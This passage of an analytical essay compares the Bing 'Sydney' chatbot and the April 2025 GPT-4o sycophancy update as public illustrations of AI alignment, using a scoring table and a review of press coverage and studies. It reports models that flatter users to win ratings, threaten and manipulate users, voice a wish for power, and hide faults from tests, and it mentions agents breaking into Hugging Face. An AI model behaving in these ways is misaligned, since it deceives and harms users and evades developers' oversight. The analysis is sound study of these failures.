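The last point connects an ordinary fault with the larger worry about systems that hide what they are doing. Without it, a reader could understand the April update and still think alignment is about customer complaints.

The table scores each point 0, 1 or 2. For the events, 2 means the known facts clearly illustrate the point, 1 means they partly do, and 0 means they do not. For the coverage, 2 means nearly all the reports made the point or took it for granted, 1 means some or a narrow majority did, and 0 means few or none did. Sydney's coverage scores are based on six reports: Roose's column, TIME, Tangermann, Fortune, *Bing Unbound* and The American Spectator. GPT-4o's are based mainly on the twelve reports compared earlier.

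| Point | Sydney: events | Sydney: coverage | April update: events | April update: coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The fault comes from training | 1. Likely, but outsiders had to infer it | 1. Roose traced the replies to patterns in human writing | 2. OpenAI blamed training and had to replace the model | 1. Seven of the twelve reports explained this |
| The goal and the rewarded proxy differ | 0. Nobody has identified a proxy that favoured threats | 0. Hardly discussed | 2. OpenAI's rules forbade flattery, and users' clicks rewarded it | 1. Six of the twelve blamed thumbs ratings |
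| Tests can pass a faulty model | 1. Microsoft tested at length, but had reportedly received a warning | 1. Roose quoted Scott on the limits of the laboratory | 2. Test scores and the A/B test looked good | 1. Common after 2 May, often as a slip in testing |
| Nobody intended it | 2. No search company wants to threaten its customers | 2. Reports described a malfunction | 1. OpenAI opposed flattery but rewarded approval on purpose | 1. Later reports and lawsuits alleged design |
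| No feeling or malice is needed | 1. True, but the replies were full of both | 1. Roose denied sentience and described a personality | 2. The scoring of replies is explanation enough | 2. Few reporters imagined a mind |
| A more capable model could hide it better | 0. The fault was in plain view | 0. Predictions of worse behaviour, not subtler behaviour | 1. Milder flattery survived the rollback | 0. VentureBeat was an exception |
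| Total out of 12 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 6 |

The April update scores far higher than Sydney on the events but only one point higher on the coverage, and a reader who disagreed with one score could erase that lead. GPT-4o was therefore a much better example of the alignment problem than Sydney, but the press used it only slightly better to explain the problem.

The totals also weight the six points equally, which is debatable. Without the two points about training and proxies, the April update still leads 6 to 4 on events, but it ties with Sydney at 4 each on coverage. Someone who thinks the public mainly needs to know that AI can go wrong unintentionally would give Sydney more credit than the table does.

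Microsoft's testing failed in much the same way as OpenAI's. Microsoft and OpenAI had been trying to provoke harmful replies from GPT-4 since the late summer of 2022, and a separate team had tested the Bing chatbot in several rounds. According to Parakhin, Microsoft concentrated on accuracy, security and the usual responsible AI issues. When the chatbot wrote to Roose about engineering a deadly virus, a safety filter deleted the message, but its declarations of love went through. Like OpenAI's safety evaluations in April 2025, Microsoft's safeguards were better at catching recognised dangers than at catching a chatbot that treated its users badly.

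### The case for the April update

OpenAI published a cause for the April episode that readers can follow without technical knowledge. Much of the episode can be explained by the model's training on user ratings, which rewarded it for pleasing users, just as a lecturer whose salary depended on student ratings might set easier exams. The public has no comparable explanation for Sydney, because Microsoft described when the chatbot misbehaved but not what in its training made it do so.

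Readers can also follow the same explanation without imagining a mind. Sydney's "I'm in love with you" could make readers wonder whether the machine meant it, and even Roose, who knew better, lay awake after reading it. In April, GPT-4o told users it was proud of them, but hardly anyone took this as evidence of pride, so readers could go straight to asking why a company had built something that talked like this.

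ChatGPT's users could also check the reported behavior themselves by opening the app and typing in a bad business plan. Microsoft had given Bing Chat only to selected testers, and Karnofsky, a professional commentator on AI, wrote about it without having access. ChatGPT's users could also compare its answers with those they remembered from a few weeks earlier, which made it obvious that the developer had changed something. Sydney had no earlier version that the public knew and trusted, so its behavior looked like the model's true nature.

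OpenAI's public Model Spec told the model not to flatter, so readers could see what the company had intended. Sydney's rules were known only from texts that users had extracted from the chatbot. Gwern considered the leaked versions unreliable, while another commenter had reproduced the text many times and thought at least part of it genuine. This dispute over Sydney's intended goal made it difficult to use the chatbot to teach the difference between a goal and a behaviour.

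### The case against it

The published explanation is OpenAI's own. The company hedged it and gave no figures, and nobody outside the company has been able to test it. A simple story about thumbs-up clicks may be easy to remember partly because it leaves out the other changes in the update. Still, an incomplete explanation that identifies the right kind of cause is more useful than no explanation.

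The word "annoying", which Altman supplied and headline writers repeated, is a more serious handicap because it makes the fault sound minor. Sydney was sometimes treated lightly too. TIME felt the need to tell its readers that the threats were "no laughing matter", and DeepLearning.AI advertised its round-up as a list of "wacky behavior". But nobody had to explain why a threat might be bad, whereas reporters first had to persuade readers that flattery was a problem, which many didn't try to do.

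The quick repair may also have misled people. Users complained, the company apologised, and the old model was back within days, which suggests that the public will notice such faults and that companies can easily reverse them. Both inferences are weak, because the restored version was sycophantic too and most people who used it never learned that. The rollback hid a point that Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute makes in VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong*. He says that people were talking about GPT-4o because it was "really, really bad at being a sycophant", and predicts that AI will become better at it.

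Microsoft's limit on turns had offered the same comfort in 2023, so this objection does not favour Sydney. Karnofsky's point about false reassurance applies to both cases, and perhaps more to OpenAI's, because withdrawing a model looks like a real cure, whereas a limit of five questions was obviously a stopgap.

The objection that does favour Sydney is that its messages would give a reader some idea of the larger dangers AI safety researchers fear, which the April screenshots would not. Sydney wrote that it wanted to be free and powerful, and that its rules mattered more than not harming a user. As far as anyone knows, GPT-4o did not hide anything from its testers or try to gain power, and it said nothing about wanting to.

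But the idea would rest on poor evidence. Roose asked for the dark desires of a hypothetical hidden self and received a list typical of science fiction. He would probably have received a contented persona if he had asked for one. A model's description of its aims, given on request, is a poor guide to what it would do if it could act, and Bing could not hack computers or break out of anything. The Sydney episode drew attention to power-seeking without showing that the danger was real. Although the April update didn't raise that subject, it exposed a mechanism that people who worry about power-seeking take seriously, in which training strengthens whatever earns a high score.

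Whether Sydney or GPT-4o gave the more accurate idea of alignment depends partly on which alignment problem is meant, and commentators still dispute whether the April update was an alignment failure. GPT-4o is clearly the better example of the everyday problem of getting a model to do what its developers intend and its users need. For the larger problem, GPT-4o better shows how a model can go wrong, but Sydney better conveyed the danger.

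### What Sydney did better

Sydney got attention, including from people who could act on it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that it started another conversation inside OpenAI about misaligned models and how they might manipulate people. The April 2025 episode is not known to have had a similar effect on the company's thinking about the larger risks. The discussion then was about tests and launch decisions.

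However, the 2023 discussion of Sydney did not lead to a release test for sycophancy, one of the simplest forms of manipulation. OpenAI's staff had seen from Sydney that a chatbot might manipulate people's emotions, but two years later the company still relied on testers' impressions to notice sycophancy.

Roose also drew a better conclusion from an evening of Sydney's invented feelings than his headline suggests. He wrote that he no longer thought factual errors were the biggest problem with these models. He worried instead that the technology would learn to influence its users, "sometimes persuading them to act in destructive and harmful ways". That is a fair summary of what relatives and lawyers alleged about ChatGPT from 2025 on, and it was more perceptive than most of the early reports on the April update.

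Anyone who compared Sydney with ChatGPT in 2023 could also see a basic fact about alignment that the April update could not show, that good behaviour has to be trained into a language model. People who had met ChatGPT first could easily assume that such systems were naturally polite. If Gwern was right about the missing RLHF, Sydney showed how one of the most capable models of its time behaved with less of the training that had made ChatGPT agreeable.

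The publicity about Sydney may have made later models more likely to behave like it. Gwern predicted that every article and screenshot about Sydney would end up in the training data for later models, which would then know the character and could imitate it. About eighteen months later he wrote that people had reported similar behaviour in other systems, including Microsoft's Copilot and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, possibly as a result of the Sydney chats. That is a guess, since such models could have learned to play a resentful machine from novels.

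Gwern used Sydney to argue that nobody should expect a single incident to settle the debate about AI risk. He wrote that a "warning shot" is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation", because people can see the same incident as a warning or a minor bug. If that's right, the choice of incident matters less than what people already believe when they hear of it. Hubinger's readers saw evidence of misalignment in Sydney, while others saw an improvised play. Similarly, Adler saw the April update as a warning, and Willison saw it as a bug in ChatGPT's personality.

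### Whether either episode changed what people understand

No study appears to have tested how Sydney or the April update affected the public's understanding of alignment, so the comparison above is based only on what the coverage contained. Existing research deals with related questions.

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, cites a study by Hoes and Gilardi in which accounts of existential risk made participants more concerned about catastrophe without making them less concerned about present harms. This counts against the common objection that stories about rogue machines, like Sydney, distract people from ordinary harms. So there is little reason to think that Roose's column made its readers less likely to care about a flattering chatbot. The finding applies to individuals, and the review leaves open whether governments and funders are distracted.

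There is less evidence than one would expect that describing a chatbot as if it had a personality misleads people. Inie and Druga (2024), in *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, showed 954 people descriptions of invented AI products, some in human terms and some in plain ones. Overall, the human terms did not make people trust the products more, and the type of product seemed to matter more than the wording. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) cites this study and another with a similar overall result, and notes that effects may depend on the technology, the wording and what researchers measure. Trust also differs from understanding, since someone could distrust Sydney and still believe that it was angry.

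*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed the audience of a talk and discussion at Harvard on how likely advanced AI was to cause an existential catastrophe if its development went unimpeded. The median answer rose from 50% before the event to 70% afterward, and it rose most among people who knew least about the subject. The survey shows that a sustained argument can change the minds of people who have come to hear it, though an audience that starts at 50% is hardly typical of the public. It doesn't show that a news story does the same, or that the higher estimates were better informed.

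Polls from autumn 2026 show widespread concern about AI but not its cause. In The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, a Reuters/Ipsos survey of 1,277 adults found that 39% thought AI was having a negative effect on society, up from 36% in August. If the August sample was about the same size, the three-point change could be due to chance. Respondents had also heard a lot of other news, and 69% had followed the AI companies' calls for a slowdown. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it.

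Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) comes closest to separating kinds of fear. It found that 73% were concerned about a possible threat to human survival, but Brian O'Neill, an associate dean at the university, said that Americans were much more worried about people using AI to harm others. Someone who fears misuse doesn't necessarily understand misalignment, in which a model can go wrong even when everyone involved means well, as both Sydney and the April update showed.

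An inexpensive experiment could settle part of the question. Researchers could give one group Roose's column on Sydney, a second group a report on the April update that explains the reward signal, and a third group an unrelated article. They could then ask readers where the fault came from, whether the company intended it, whether the chatbot had feelings, and whether passing the company's tests would prove a new model safe. The survey would need this range of questions because asking only how worried people were would favour Sydney, and asking only about thumbs-up ratings would favour GPT-4o.

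Such an experiment could now include the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, on which OpenAI and outside investigators have published technical reports. The incident is closer to Sydney in drama and to the April update in documentation. It differs from both because the AI systems acted against a third party instead of only writing to a user.
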